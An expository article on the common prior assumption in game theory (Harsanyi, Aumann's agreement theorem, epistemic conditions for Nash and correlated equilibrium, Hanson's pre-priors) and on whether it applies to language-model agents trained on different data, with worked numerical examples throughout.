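# The common prior assumption for AI agents trained on different data

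## Priors, common knowledge and language models

The common prior assumption is a standard premise of game theory and information economics. It holds that all the agents in a model start from the same probability distribution over possible states of the world, and that any later difference of opinion comes from what each has observed. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) made a version of it central to the theory of games whose players do not fully know the rules. Well-known results about agreement, betting and strategic play depend on the assumption.

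The common prior assumption is hard to apply to agents built on language models. Developers choose a model's initial training text, the later training that shapes its answers, and often the instructions and documents it receives when it answers. Two agents can share one of these and differ in the others, and it isn't obvious which of those differences are differences in information.

### Four tickets in a box

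Someone draws a ticket from a box of four, numbered 1 to 4. Tickets 1 and 4 win a prize. Ann hears only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob hears only whether the number is 4. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) uses the same structure, with Greek letters in place of tickets.

A *state of the world* is a complete description of everything that matters to the problem, which here is the number on the ticket. An *event* is a set of states, such as {1, 4} for "the ticket wins". An agent's *information partition* divides the states into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. An agent knows an event when every state in the agent's cell belongs to that event. If the ticket is number 4, Bob knows that it wins and Ann does not.

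A *prior* is an agent's probabilities before it takes account of private information. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the draw is fair, so they give each ticket a prior probability of 1/4. A *posterior* is the agent's probabilities after conditioning, which means dropping the states outside the cell and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If the ticket is number 1, Ann is left with tickets 1 and 2, one of which wins, so her posterior for a win is 1/2. Bob is left with tickets 1, 2 and 3, so his posterior is 1/3. They disagree only because they heard different things.

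A *common prior* is a single distribution that yields every agent's posterior when conditioned on that agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that in a model with finitely many states, each agent taken alone always has some prior that yields its posteriors. The assumption is restrictive only because it requires the same prior for every agent.

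Suppose Bob suspects a rigged draw and gives ticket 1 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. After hearing "not 4", he thinks ticket 1 is three times as likely as ticket 2, while Ann, after hearing "low", thinks they are equally likely. A single prior could produce both beliefs only if it gave tickets 1 and 2 zero probability, but then their other ratios would force tickets 3 and 4 to zero as well. Ann and Bob therefore have *different priors* in the strict sense that no common prior exists.

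Now suppose Bob suspects ticket 4 instead, giving it probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If he hears "not 4", he gives each remaining ticket 1/3, and if he hears "4", he is certain of it, just as he would be if he had thought the draw fair. The fair distribution still generates everyone's posteriors, so a common prior exists even though Bob and Ann started with different probabilities. Whether a common prior exists depends on the agents' posteriors across everything they might have learned.

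### Knowing what the other knows

When ticket 1 is drawn in the fair draw, Ann knows that Bob's posterior is 1/3, because a low number rules out ticket 4. Bob knows it too, so his posterior is *mutual knowledge*, meaning that every agent knows it. But Bob cannot rule out ticket 3. If the ticket were 3, Ann would have heard "high" and could not have ruled out ticket 4, and if it were 4, Bob would be certain of a win. So Bob does not know that Ann knows his posterior.

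A fact is *common knowledge* among a group of agents when every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and mathematicians studied common knowledge before economists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Public events produce common knowledge. If two people are present when something happens and see each other there, it is common knowledge between them that it happened.

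Aumann gave a test for common knowledge that avoids the endless chain. It starts with the true state, adds every state that either agent cannot tell apart from it, and repeats this for each added state until there are no more to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in all the collected states. If the true state is ticket 1, Ann cannot rule out ticket 2 and Bob cannot rule out ticket 3. At ticket 3, Ann could not rule out ticket 4, so ticket 4 is also included. Bob's posterior is not 1/3 at ticket 4, so his posterior of 1/3 is not common knowledge. Ann's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 whichever ticket comes up. By Aumann's theorem, agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of unequal posteriors, though they can have mutual knowledge of them, as Ann and Bob do.

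### Harsanyi's regress

Harsanyi studied games whose players, unlike Ann and Bob, do not know exactly what game they are in. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither knows exactly what the other's costs and financial resources are, or how much the other knows about its own. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be (a first-order expectation). The second firm's price depends in turn on what it expects the first firm's costs to be, so the first firm must also form an expectation about that expectation (second-order), and so on without end. In a game of n players, each player needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of the theory of such games. Aumann had already shown how to define these hierarchies of probabilities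 rigorously, but they remained too cumbersome to use.

The solution was to give each player a *type*, a full description of their private information and beliefs, including what they privately know about costs, resources and payoffs. Before play begins, a chance move draws a type for every player from one joint distribution. All the players know that distribution, but each sees only their own type. Ignorance of the rules then becomes ignorance of an earlier move, like a card dealt face down, and game theory already had methods for that.

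The ticket example shows how little the construction needs. Ann has two types, the one that heard "low" and the one that heard "high", and Bob has two as well. The joint distribution is:

| | Bob heard "not 4" | Bob heard "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann heard "low" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ann heard "high" | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These four numbers determine beliefs of every order. If Bob hears "not 4", he assigns probability 2/3 to Ann having heard "low" and 1/3 to her having heard "high". Ann is certain of what Bob heard if she heard "low", and thinks his two possible messages equally likely if she heard "high". This gives Bob's belief about Ann's belief about what he heard, and the same method gives each higher level.

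Harsanyi did not take the opening lottery literally. He conceded that it seems to have players exist briefly before they have their own characteristics, and he offered an alternative in which players are drawn at random from imaginary populations. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the lottery is literal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches the field's terms with those of game theory, and the common prior corresponds to the sampler that draws a new task each time the environment resets. Agents that train in one simulator can share a prior that a programmer wrote down, but nobody wrote such a sampler for the text of the internet.

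The construction requires each player's beliefs about the others' types to equal the joint distribution's conditional probabilities given that player's own type. Harsanyi called beliefs that meet this condition "consistent". Differences in beliefs must then come from information, "never from differences in the underlying model of the world" (*Data as Commodity*, 2025). That paper, a study of information markets, uses a model that violates the condition.

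Harsanyi treated consistency as a default, not as part of the definition of rational play. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he shows that the joint distribution is essentially unique whenever it exists, and he recommends using a consistent model unless there are special reasons against it. This fits his view that differences in probability should come from differences in information. He also extends the theory to inconsistent games. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed one way to handle them, which is to treat each type as a separate player with its own probabilities. Ann and Bob would become four players, and no joint distribution would be needed. Each type needs beliefs about the other types, but those beliefs don't have to come from a common prior.

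### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to better predict the next token across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. *Post-training* then changes how the model answers, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning that rewards some outputs over others. The model's *context* is everything a user supplies to it, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. For any context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *sampling*, a program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

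A language model asked how likely rain is tomorrow may write "30%". This is its stated probability of rain, which is different from the probability it assigns to the text that comes next. For example, it might have given the string "30%" a probability of .8 and the string "40%" a probability of .2. *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that a stated confidence is itself just a sequence of tokens. By default, models are not explicitly trained to state their confidence.

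Token probabilities, like the printed number, do not directly give the probability of an event. A model divides one unit of probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so an acceptable word can get a small share because it has many alternatives. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) therefore converts token probabilities before treating them as probabilities of events. A second difficulty is that the probability of a phrase can change with the wording of the prompt, as a clinical example in Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) shows. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of .45 and .15, and a rewording that carries the same information gives them .20 and .40. The likeliest phrase changes, but the total stays at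 .60. That total is still only the probability of urgent language. A further correction, fitted on cases where a reference probability is available, might turn it into a .51 probability that the patient's case is urgent.

In Dixon's experiments on two models, probabilities derived in this way did better than the numbers the same models printed, and they mostly held steady under paraphrase. They still changed with the order of the evidence, which should not happen for an agent that conditions correctly on a fixed set of facts. Other comparisons of printed and token-based confidence have mixed results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews several and finds that which does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the printed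 confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning is poor, usually worse than their token probabilities. So when two models seem to hold different probabilities, part of the difference may come from how the probabilities were obtained.

Saying that a language model has a prior requires treating its output as if it came from conditioning that prior on data. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) does this for repeated games, treating the history in the prompt as the data and the model's output distribution as the posterior prediction of what the opponent will do. The support it cites concerns repeated, stationary environments, which are much narrower than the range of tasks people give these models.

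### Four pairs of agents

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, apply the vocabulary to language models through two extreme cases. In the first, copies of a single model receive different contexts for the same question, so they share a prior but differ in information. In the second, distinct models receive the same question with no added context, so they differ only in their beliefs. The second case groups together models that differ in architecture, training data or fine-tuning. These differences are worth separating when considering the common prior assumption, because the same difference can be treated as part of the prior or as information.

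| Pair | What could count as the prior | What could count as information |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies**: one model, different contexts | What the shared weights yield before any context | Each copy's context |
| **Shared base**: one pretrained model, two post-trainings | The base model's distribution, or each finished model's own | Post-training and context, or context alone |
| **Overlapping corpora**: two models whose pretraining text is partly the same | Whatever the learning procedure favours before any text, or each finished model's own distribution | The corpus and all that follows, or context alone |
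| **Separate corpora**: two models with different text and different cut-off dates | The same two candidates | The same, with later events in one corpus only |

The copies come closest to Ann and Bob. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues ran groups of 4, 8 and 12 copies of a medical model on biomedical questions and gave the relevant abstract to one copy, chosen at random for each question. The abstract is information, but contexts also contain instructions, and an instruction such as "answer as a cautious analyst" changes what a model writes without giving it any fact about the question. Random sampling can also make two copies with identical contexts produce different numbers, and neither a prior nor information explains that difference.

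Whether two models post-trained from the same base share a prior depends on whether post-training counts as information. Fine-tuning on a set of medical case reports resembles giving the model more evidence to condition on, but other post-training does not. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on synthetic prompts that call for random draws from mathematical distributions. Afterwards the models' samples followed the intended distributions more closely, including distributions that had not been in the training. Their output probabilities changed even though the training taught them nothing new about the world. It would be a stretch to call that information, and if it isn't, the two finished models may have different priors despite their shared base.

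If two models' training corpora overlap, the shared text could be treated as a public announcement and the rest as private signals. The prior would then have to be whatever the architecture and training procedure favour before training on any documents. Aumann's framework also assumes that each agent's information partition is common knowledge. He argued that this loses no generality, because a full description of the state already includes how each agent got its information. For language models, that description would have to include which documents went into each corpus, and each model would need probabilities over the other's training data as well as over the world.

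Different cut-off dates are the clearest case of information in pretraining, as when one corpus covers an election and the other stops a month before it. Other differences between separate corpora are harder to classify. If one developer filters out a kind of source, what remains is evidence about the world only for a learner that accounts for the filter. An agent also cannot condition on anything it has given probability zero, since the rule would divide by zero, so a model whose corpus left out some possibility altogether could not reach it by updating on evidence. Luo and colleagues allow an extreme version of this in their second case, where two models' distributions may be mutually singular, meaning that each puts all its probability on states that the other rules out.

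## What the agreement and equilibrium theorems require

Only some results in game theory depend on a common prior. Aumann's agreement theorem and his later result on correlated equilibrium both require one. The standard result on Nash equilibrium requires one only when there are three or more players. The proofs are short, and where a common prior matters, one can identify the step that fails without it.

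### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them that one gives an event probability q₁ and the other gives it q₂, then q₁ = q₂. He published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

Let A be the event, p the common prior, and P the set of states collected by Aumann's test for common knowledge. The test adds every state that Ann or Bob cannot tell apart from one already collected, so P consists of whole cells of Ann's partition and also of Bob's.

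1. Ann's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in each of her cells inside P. For each such cell C, this means p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C).
2. Adding these equations over all her cells in P gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P).
3. The same steps for Bob give p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P).
4. Dividing by p(P) shows that q₁ and q₂ both equal p(A given P), so they are the same number.

With different priors, the last step fails. Ann's and Bob's posteriors would each equal the probability of A given P under their own prior, so the two could differ.

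Each person's posteriors, averaged over P with the prior's weights, must equal p(A given P). A posterior that is the same throughout P must therefore equal p(A given P) itself. In the ticket example, P contains all four tickets and the prior probability of a win is 1/2. Ann's posterior is 1/2 in both of her cells. Bob's is 1/3 with weight 3/4 and 1 with weight 1/4, which also averages 1/2. Because Bob's posterior varies within P, the theorem doesn't apply, and their posteriors can differ at ticket 1 even though each knows the other's.

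### Exchanging posteriors

Ann and Bob can reach agreement by taking turns to announce their probability of a win. Ann goes first and says 1/2, which she would have said whatever she had heard, so Bob learns nothing. He says 1/3, which publicly rules out ticket 4. Ann says 1/2 again, and this time Bob learns that she did not hear "high", because then only ticket 3 would have remained and she would have said 0. He rules out ticket 3 and says 1/2 too.

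Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If one person sees heads and the other sees tails, they announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Each can then work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose each made four tosses, with results HHHT and HTTT, and neither knows how many the other made. The posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but a posterior of 2/3 could now come from one toss or from several. Each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, so their posteriors may still differ after one exchange. They would then have to revise their posteriors, using their prior on how many tosses each was allowed, and announce them again. Aumann said this continues until the posteriors are equal.

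In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior and finite partitions will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their posteriors. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have said something else. A finite partition can be refined only finitely many times, so the announcements eventually stop changing anything. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Scott Aaronson later concluded that complexity is no major barrier to such agreement.

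For any number n, there are examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. The posterior they agree on can also differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their information directly. Suppose Ann sees the toss of one fair coin, Bob sees the toss of another, and they estimate the probability that the two match. Both say 1/2 whatever they saw, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although pooling their information would settle the question. Such cases are rare because they depend on exact probabilities. If Bob's coin were even slightly biased, Ann's posterior would depend on what she saw and would reveal it to Bob.

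Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) showed in *Rational Dialogues* that a transcript can rule out little. Some common prior and pair of partitions will generate any given finite sequence of alternating opinions exactly and end in agreement, provided that whenever one person says 0 or 1, the other agrees immediately. For example, two people could both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4.

The proof builds the dialogue backwards. To put a new opinion b in front of a dialogue that already works, it adds two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. It weights them to make the speaker's posterior b in every cell, so saying b reveals nothing. The listener can tell the added states from the old ones and would answer 0 or 1 in them, so any answer in between publicly rules them out, and the old dialogue continues as before. A log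 in which two AI agents keep repeating different numbers therefore does not by itself show that they have different priors, unless one of them has claimed certainty.

### When the prior is shared but not common knowledge

In stating the theorem, Aumann says only that the two people have the same prior, but his model also assumes that it is common knowledge which prior they share. Lederman points out this requirement in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* and gives an example with two people, Evens and Odds, and six states numbered 1 to 6. The event is that the number is even.

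Evens learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Evens has a uniform prior, so its posterior for the event is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In states 1 to 3, Odds also has the uniform prior, and its posterior is 1/3. In states 4 to 6, Odds has a different prior, with 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the other five states. Conditioning that prior on {4, 5, 6} also gives a posterior of 1/3. Since the posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3 in all six states, they are common knowledge.

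Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds then have the same prior and both condition on it correctly, but they still disagree, even though their disagreement is common knowledge. This can happen because Odds cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Evens could not rule out state 4, where Odds would have the other prior. So Odds knows that they share a prior but doesn't know that Evens knows it.

Common knowledge that agents share a prior does not guarantee that they agree. In Lederman's second example, Leo and Ulrich have the same prior as each other in every state, but that prior varies from state to state. Their posteriors for one event are 2/3 and 1/2 in every state, so the posteriors are also common knowledge.

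Aumann had an answer to this sort of case in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He argued that priors must be common knowledge, because a state that left a player's prior open would be an incomplete description and could be split into several. Lederman includes the priors in the description of each state but drops the requirement that a person have the same prior in every state. He argues that the usual reason for assuming common priors, that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, doesn't justify that requirement.

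Lederman's set-up seems more realistic for AI agents. Suppose two copies of a model discuss a forecast, each with its own documents, and neither has been told what the other is. They have the same weights, so on the most natural reading they have the same prior. But neither can rule out that its partner is a different model with a different prior. They are then in the same position as Evens and Odds, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree, however well they condition on their evidence.

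Copies of a model may not recognise each other. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from that of other models. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. Earlier findings conflict. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own outputs, while Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent ability. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Tran (2026) located an internal marker for a model's own messages, but six models carried the marker without recognising the messages. Even if each copy recognised the other's style, they would have only mutual knowledge that they were copies, and the theorem needs common knowledge.

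An operator could get closer by putting the same notice in both contexts, saying that both agents run on one model and that both have received the notice. That would deal with Evens and Odds' problem, but Leo and Ulrich's would remain if the copies were unsure what their shared prior was. A copy could try to predict what its partner would say in another context by asking what it would say there itself, though this helps only as far as it can predict its own answers.

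Lederman identifies three more assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge that both people condition correctly, that each knows what they know, and that neither has updated on something false. In one of his examples, a person called Yes is certain of a true proposition, and Maybe thinks Yes might be wrong. Neither has a false belief, yet they disagree even though their beliefs are common knowledge. Aumann similarly remarked in 1976 that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. There are grounds for the same suspicion about language models, since Dixon found that their probabilities change with the order of the evidence.

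### Nash equilibrium with two players

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A *mixed* strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players must know for their beliefs to form such an equilibrium. In their model, each player chooses a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about it. A player's *conjecture* is a probability distribution over the others' actions. A player is *rational* if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs, and *knows* something if they give it probability 1.

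If rational players know their own payoffs and one another's actions, those actions form a Nash equilibrium. The paper's Theorem A covers two players who are unsure of each other's actions. If their payoff functions, their rationality and their conjectures about what the other will do are mutual knowledge, those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The players in the paper are Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he is certain that she is rational. He therefore gives positive probability only to actions that are best replies to her conjecture. The same argument applies to Rowena's conjecture about Colin. So each conjecture puts weight only on best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

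This argument does not use a common prior. Rowena's conjecture is about Colin's action and Colin's is about Rowena's, so there is no third player about whom they could disagree. The conclusion is also modest, because only the conjectures must be in equilibrium, not the actions the players take.

The demanding condition is that each player must know what the other expects. Aumann and Brandenburger's example is a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. An AI agent would be in a similar position if it had access to the data its opponent uses to predict its behaviour. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of the example. They allow that the salesman's conjecture might even be common knowledge, but they think mutual knowledge is more likely, which is all Theorem A requires.

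### Three or more players

Adding a third player, Matt, creates two complications. Rowena and Colin may disagree about what Matt will do, in which case it isn't clear whose conjecture should count as his strategy. And Matt's conjecture is about pairs of actions, so he may think Rowena's and Colin's choices are correlated, but in a Nash equilibrium the players' mixed strategies are independent.

Theorem B deals with both by adding two conditions, a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. If these hold, and the players' payoffs and rationality are mutual knowledge, then for each player, all the others agree about what that player will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

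The proof reuses the averaging step from the agreement theorem. It conditions the common prior on the event that the conjectures are common knowledge, which gives a distribution over everyone's actions. Throughout that event, Matt's conjecture about the other two players is the same whichever action he takes, so his action is independent of theirs under the conditioned prior. The same holds for Rowena and Colin, so all three actions are independent. Each player's conjecture also comes from this distribution, so any two players agree about the third. The argument from Theorem A then shows that every action with positive probability is a best reply.

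One of the paper's counterexamples shows what happens without a common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena gets 1 if they match, and Colin gets 1 if they don't. Matt's choice doesn't affect them, but his own payoff depends on whether they match:

| Matt's choice | Rowena and Colin match | They do not match |
|---|---|---|
| West | 3 | 0 |
| East | 2 | 2 |

Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and both are certain that Matt will choose West. Matt gives probability 3/8 to both choosing heads, 3/8 to both choosing tails, and 1/8 to each of the two mismatches. He expects 3 × 3/4 = 2¼ from West and 2 from East, so West is rational for him. All of this is common knowledge. The players even agree about each individual, since Matt also thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails.

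These shared conjectures still do not form a Nash equilibrium. If Rowena and Colin mixed independently, they would match half the time, so Matt's expected payoff from West would be only 1½ and he should choose East. No common prior could produce these beliefs, because Rowena's and Colin's posteriors are possible only if all four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely under the prior, and Matt's posterior rules that out. Matt's beliefs would make sense if Rowena and Colin were copies of one model that tended to choose alike, and theirs would make sense if neither knew this.

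The common knowledge condition also matters. Another example in the paper uses the same game, with a common prior over three boxes of states whose total weights are 36, 12 and 4. Rowena and Colin know which box they are in. Matt sometimes cannot tell a match in one box from a mismatch in the next, which is a third as likely, so he has the same conjecture as before. At a state in the middle box, everyone knows everyone's conjecture, yet the conjectures again fail to form an equilibrium. Adding more boxes makes "everyone knows that everyone knows" true to any finite depth, but the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium.

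Aumann and Brandenburger note that mutual knowledge is enough without a common prior if one assumes that the players agree about what each individual will do and treat the others' choices as independent. They thought independence was dubious to assume outright, and it is even more dubious for agents that may share a model.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, players' actions need not be independent. A chance device draws an action for every player, each player learns only their own, and nobody gains by departing from it. Aumann's 1987 paper includes a game of "chicken" as an example. If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both push ahead, each gets 0. Suppose the device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally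 likely to yield or push, so they expect 4 from yielding and 3½ from pushing. A player told to push knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by pushing instead of 6 by yielding. Each player averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium.

The paper's main theorem is that rational players with a common prior behave as if there were such a device. A state of the world here includes every player's action. If the players have a common prior, and each player's action maximises their expected payoff at every state given their information, then the prior's distribution over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium. Rationality at every state is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

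The proof starts with one of a player's cells, where the chosen action does at least as well on average as any alternative. Multiplying this inequality by the cell's prior probability and summing over the player's cells shows that the player cannot gain by any rule for departing from the chosen actions, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Each player's sum uses that player's own prior, and a common prior makes all the inequalities hold for one distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* likewise attributes the correlated equilibrium to rationality and its objectivity to the common prior.

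Aumann shows how much changes without a common prior, using a game in which the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only optimal play is top and left, which wins the row player 1. Suppose instead that the row player always chooses middle or bottom, and the column player always chooses middle or right. Whichever they choose, the row player thinks there is a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 9. The column player thinks the same about their own chances. Each expects to win 3, so neither wants to switch to top or left, which they expect to be worth only 2. Both are rational given their beliefs, and both expect to profit from a zero-sum game. Aumann called this a *subjective* correlated equilibrium and thought the concept too weak to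 be much use in predicting how people will play, though later work on players with different priors has tried to improve on it.

A common prior and rationality are also not sufficient if a player reasons badly about their own ignorance. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives an example with three equally likely states. One player knows the state and plays up in states 1 and 3 and down in state 2. The other recognises state 2 when it occurs, but in states 1 and 3 considers both the actual state and state 2 possible, failing to notice that they would have known if the state were 2. This second player gets 0 for left and 2 for right if the opponent plays up, and 3 for left and 0 for right if the opponent plays down. In states 1 and 3, they think up and down are equally likely, so they expect 1½ from left and 1 from right. Left is also better in state 2, so they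 always play left. This averages 1 over the three states, while always playing right would average 4/3.

### Weaker conditions

Later authors found that these equilibrium results don't need a full common prior. In *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, Barelli (2009) derives both Nash and correlated equilibrium from a weaker condition, *action-consistency*, with weaker requirements on common knowledge. Action-consistency corresponds to players having no bets to make with each other on verifiable events, while a common prior also excludes bets about what someone privately believes. The weaker condition is useful for AI agents because their actions leave a record, whereas a bet about what a model believes is much harder to settle.

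Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, weaken the requirements again by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players. In Lederman's generalisation of their result, agreement passes from one player to the next along a network of pairs. The network must stay connected if any single player is removed, so that the others can agree about that player without going through them. Bach and Tsakas's conditions do not require everyone to believe that everyone is rational. By contrast, Ben Polak observed in 1999 that common knowledge of payoffs and conjectures in Theorem B implies common knowledge of rationality.

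Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, derived correlated equilibrium differently, from the requirement that the players' behaviour leave no opportunity for arbitrage. They obtained a weakened form of the common prior assumption as a theorem.

| Result | Players | Common prior needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann's agreement theorem | 2 | Yes, and it must be common knowledge which prior it is |
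| Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis on exchanging posteriors | 2 | Yes |
| Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A (Nash equilibrium) | 2 | No |
| Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem B (Nash equilibrium) | 3 or more | Yes |
| Aumann's 1987 theorem (correlated equilibrium) | Any number | Yes; otherwise the equilibrium is only subjective |
| Barelli on Nash and correlated equilibrium | Any number | No; action-consistency is enough |
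| Bach and Tsakas on Nash equilibrium | Any number | No; weaker conditions on some pairs are enough |

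## The view that probabilities differ only because information differs

Several writers have defended the common prior assumption as a requirement of rationality. They hold that two rational agents with the same information would give every event the same probability, so if their probabilities differ, one must have learned something the other has not. For language models, the obvious candidate for the source of this difference in information is the training data.

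### Harsanyi's observer

Harsanyi imagines a "properly informed observer" watching the process that puts the players into their game. The observer has exactly the information that the players share. In the price competition between two firms, the observer knows how costs and resources vary among firms of this kind, but not either firm's own costs. The joint distribution over the players' types describes the process as this observer sees it.

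Each firm can reach the observer's position by setting aside what it alone knows. If only one distribution is reasonable given the observer's information, both firms will arrive at it, and each can then recover its actual beliefs by conditioning on its private information. A firm that wanted to start from a different distribution would need a reason, and any good reason would be information. So people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann counts experience, upbringing and genetic makeup as information.

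The argument relies heavily on the premise that only one distribution is reasonable. This premise is plausible for a fair draw from a box of tickets, but much less so for the costs of firms in a new industry. The economists Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul do not accept the argument.

### Tracing a difference back to its cause

When two people attribute a disagreement to different priors, Aaronson asks in *The Complexity of Agreement* what made their priors differ. The cause might be their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. Whatever they name as the first influence, they had the same prior before it and then conditioned on that experience, so what they call different priors are different posteriors. Following Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, Aaronson traces the difference back to conception, where only DNA is left to differ. But it is hard to have much confidence in an opinion if you know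 that you would hold the opposite one with different genes. He adds that, for all you know, someone switched your prior with another person's at birth.

The last step removes genes as well. According to *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), being born as yourself and not as someone else is one more fact to condition on. Everyone then starts as a mind without a body, and nothing distinguishes one such mind from another.

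The regress is also a reply to people who say they interpret the evidence differently. Aaronson points out that people with a common prior would share prior probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. He had found that complexity was not a major barrier to agreement, so he thought attention should return to where different priors come from.

The weak point is the claim that the two people had the same prior before the first influence. Removing every cause of difference may leave two identical things, but they need not have any probabilities, just as a fertilised egg has no opinions. Some influences also don't work as evidence. For example, a blow to the head can change someone's opinions without giving them any information.

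### Hanson's pre-priors

Hanson's own argument does not need an actual earlier self. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) begins with a limitation of the standard models, which make every agent's prior common knowledge, so agents cannot assign probabilities to the ways their priors might have come about. Such beliefs seem relevant to whether a prior is rational. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson gives the example of someone who learns that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago, and who would probably want to reverse the change.

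To represent beliefs about origins, Hanson builds a larger model. Each of its states combines an ordinary state of the world with a list of which agent gets which prior. A *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these combinations. It describes what an agent would think before learning anything, including which prior it was going to have. Different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson imposes only one condition, which he calls *pre-rationality*: if an agent conditions its pre-prior on the full list of priors, the result must be its own prior. For agent i, with prior pᵢ and pre-prior qᵢ, this means that for every ordinary event E,

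qᵢ(E given p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Only agent i's own prior appears on the right-hand side. So under agent i's pre-prior, the other agents' priors don't change the probability of E once agent i's own prior is given.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first gives it probability 0.7 and the second 0.4, and imagine that their priors had been swapped. By the condition, the first astronomer's pre-prior must give an infinite universe probability 0.7 given the actual assignment and 0.4 given the swapped one. So the first astronomer must think that getting the 0.7 prior is a sign that the universe is infinite. If the astronomer thinks the assignment of priors is unrelated to the size of the universe, the two priors must be equal.

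Ordinary accounts of where opinions come from don't support the belief that one's own prior is special in this way. If there were a gene for optimism, Mendel's rules would give two siblings the same chance of inheriting it, and whether optimism was warranted would not affect who got it. A tendency shared by the whole species might be consistent with pre-rationality, but it could not explain why two humans differ. Some people might learn more from their culture than others, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information. Agents with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from.

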